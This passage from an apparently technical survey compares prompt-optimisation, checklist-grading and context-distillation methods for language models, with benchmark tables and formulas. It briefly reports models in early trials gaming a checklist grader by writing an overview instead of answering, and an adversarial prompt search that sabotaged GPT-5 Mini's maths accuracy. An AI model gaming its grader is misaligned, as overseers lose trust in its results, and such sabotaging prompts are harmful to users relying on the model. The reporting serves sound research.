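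Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, where a run is one graded attempt at a task.

| Benchmark | Untreated | GRPO | GEPA | Runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step search) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
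| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO counts only the 678 runs before GEPA found its best IFBench prompt. By total budget, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer runs. GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME.

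In this comparison, GEPA had access to the written feedback while GRPO received only a score, so some of GEPA's advantage may come from that extra information rather than from changing the prompt instead of the weights.

Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### Adding lessons one at a time

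A model that repeatedly rewrites a list can delete most of its contents. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that kept notes for an agent and cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

The ACE method adds short entries to the list and leaves the existing ones in place. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the attempt and turns them into entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counts of how often it helped or misled the model.

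On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.4. GEPA reached 46.4 and needed 1,434 runs, compared with 357 for ACE. ACE still scored 55.1 without a separate step for drawing lessons and with only one pass through the training tasks, so much of its gain didn't depend on these refinements.

ACE needs feedback that shows when it has failed. It scored 57.2 on AppWorld without being given the correct answers, because the software reports whether the agent's code ran. FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial reports, gives no such feedback. ACE raised accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers for its training examples, but accuracy fell to 67.3% when it had to learn during the test without correct answers.

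The lists can be long, but they work well with prompt caching. In a test with GPT-5.1, the cache supplied 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input cost by 82.6%.

### Smaller gains in later tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran GEPA's official code on DeepSeek-V3.1, and the model gained 4.0 points on AppWorld and 3.4 on two financial tests. GEPA's developers reported a much larger gain of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, but they used a different model and different tasks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

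ACE did less well when Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) adapted it, in *Counterfactual Distillation*, to four agent benchmarks and two small models already trained with GRPO. Accuracy changed by at most about 3 points in either direction, and the average change was close to zero. ACE also leaves open how to produce new entries and which entries to show the model as the list grows. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a system for education in Vietnam, reports that both of these design choices can fail in practice.

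None of these tests repeated the original tasks with the original models, so they show that the results generalize only to a limited extent, not that the results failed to reproduce.

### Signs of overfitting

A list overfits when its rules work on the tasks used to write or select them but not on new ones. The clearest sign of this is on IFBench, where a version of GEPA that also merges parts of different prompts scored 28.23 with Qwen3-8B, almost 9 points below the untreated model. A version that always develops the best prompt so far scored 30.44. Both versions select prompts by their validation scores, so prompts that did well in validation probably did badly on the test.

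Agrawal and colleagues blame the merging result on poorly timed merges. They also found a smaller gap between validation and test scores than earlier work on prompt optimisation had, so overfitting may not be typical of GEPA.

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* claims that another method, Training-Free GRPO, overfits. That method raised Qwen-Plus's score on AIME from 30% to 70% but lowered its score on financial questions from 0.265 to 0.250. The drop is weak evidence of overfitting, since asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the financial score further, to 0.230.

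A list can also help only the model that wrote it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote lessons from its own attempts at mathematics problems. The lessons helped Qwen3-8B but could make smaller Qwen3 models worse. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 75.1% with no added text, 77.4% with the lessons and 70.5% with the raw attempts. The drop with raw attempts fits the earlier finding that unmarked mistakes in a prompt do harm.

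Even irrelevant lines in a prompt can lower accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that kept the instructions but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Developers therefore need to test the whole prompt, even if every line looks harmless.

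### Using a checklist to grade answers

Model-written checklists can also be used in fine-tuning, to judge which outputs are good. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). For each of 130,000 user requests, four small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads them and writes a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, phrased as yes-or-no requirements. Each requirement has an importance weight from 0 to 100.

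The large model then grades two new answers on each requirement. It gives 25 scores from 0 to 100 and averages them. If a program can check the requirement, its result counts equally. The total score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of requirement $i$ and $s_i$ is the answer's score on it. Suppose the calendar checklist gives the date a weight of 100 and a clear title a weight of 50. A call with a perfect title but no date scores $(100 \cdot 0 + 50 \cdot 100)/150 \approx 33$, while the complete call scores 100. The two calls form a preference pair for DPO. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one requirement.

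The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the middle row, the same large model graded the answers without a checklist.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| DPO, graded without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, graded with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

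The checklist clearly improved the grading. A specialised reward model scored much higher on AlpacaEval (44.8) but lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5. Basing the checklist on actual answers also helped. Checklists written from the request alone scored 72.8 on FollowBench and did worse on IFEval, but made no difference on InFoBench.

In early trials, models learned to satisfy the checklist by writing an overview of an answer instead of answering. To prevent this, a requirement that the response address the request directly was added to every list. Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors, or roughly $5,900 at Fireworks AI's price of $8 an hour per processor. Using 5 scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent. The experiments don't include a model that was only given the checklist in its prompt, so they can't show whether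 the training was worth the cost.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the list

Context distillation, the teacher-and-student method that Penman tested on false claims, can copy the effect of a list directly, without any grading. In the version that Ye and colleagues propose, the student writes an answer without the list. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, reads the list and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The loss is

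$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the length of the student's answer in tokens, $p_t$ stands for the student's probabilities at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the teacher's, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In the calendar example, the student gives the closing brace 0.73 and the comma 0.27. Suppose the list changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence at that token is

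$$0.73 \log\frac{0.73}{0.20} + 0.27 \log\frac{0.27}{0.80} \approx 0.65$$

and it falls to zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student then still omits the date 20% of the time. Distillation copies the list's failures along with its benefits.

The older form of context distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers, while the new form corrects the student's own mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three lists contain lessons from the model's past attempts, including rules of the games, and the last is a medical prompt that another method optimised.

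| Task and model | No list | List in the prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake (a game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Sokoban (a puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |

Distillation seems to have kept most or all of the list's benefit while removing up to 16,384 tokens from each prompt. It also had little effect on scores in a separate test of following instructions. The lists appeared to work better when trained into the weights than when left in the prompt, but the comparison favours training. The student models were trained on extra problems, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. For the mathematics problems and the games, the researchers also saved the model every two steps and reported the version that scored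 highest on the test itself.

The teacher has to stay stable. When the student also served as its own constantly changing teacher, accuracy on Sokoban was only 18.8%.

### Learning from error messages

Other work gives the teacher feedback on the student's latest failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced one such method, SDPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that SDPO struggled when the model almost never succeeded, since an error message may show that a program failed but not why.

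Their method, RESD, has the model explain each failure and add reusable lessons to a list like ACE's. RESD deletes entries that have misled the model at least as often as they have helped. Only the teacher reads the list. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that search a tape for a pattern | 0.38 | 0.95 | 35.80 |
| Simulations of bouncing objects, easy | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.25 |
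| Simulations of bouncing objects, medium | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.25 |
| FiNER | 39.28 | 40.93 | 53.66 |

On FiNER, SDPO reached 50.25% when it also learned from the model's own successes, and this simpler change accounted for most of the gain. The error list mattered more on the tape problems, where the programs passed 77% of individual checks with the full method, 61% without the list and 51% without the explanations.

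RESD improved faster than GRPO at first, using one attempt per problem instead of GRPO's eight. But its performance later declined on the easy simulations, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two general weaknesses of earlier self-distillation methods: an update may not improve the model's results, and token-by-token grading can miss the later consequences of an early decision.

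### The same agents with a list and with training

Ge and colleagues compare the two routes from the same starting point, which is rare. In their training method, an agent finds the step where an attempt went wrong and writes a lesson about it. The software returns the task to that step, and the agent chooses again with the lesson in its prompt. SFT then trains the agent on the revised choices, without the lesson in the prompt, and on choices from successful attempts. The table compares this method with putting an ACE list in the prompt. All the models had already been trained with GRPO, and the figures are success rates in percent with one attempt.

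| Benchmark | Model | GRPO only | ACE list in the prompt | Lessons trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.45 | 68.65 | 66.50 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 54.95 | 54.35 | 56.25 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.46 | 66.34 | 67.50 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 72.50 | 70.32 | 71.79 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.17 | 28.45 | 27.88 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 24.25 | 25.28 | 22.70 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.15 | 61.30 | 64.60 |
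| | Llama3.1-8B | 60.43 | 60.79 | 62.00 |

Training beat the list in five of the eight cases, mostly by small margins. With 128 attempts per task, it beat the list in all eight. The two methods used different lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. Further GRPO alone raised Qwen's score on Sokoban to 70.70, higher than either method's score in the table. Alternating GRPO with training on lessons raised it to 78.70.

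The method works only if the software can return to an earlier step, which is easy in a puzzle but not after an assistant has sent an email. Lessons trained into the weights are also harder to update than a list, because each change needs another training run. Putting an updated list in the distilled model's prompt may not work well as a stopgap, because the model has learned to work without one. *When Context Returns* (2026) therefore tests distilled models both without their original context and with it restored.
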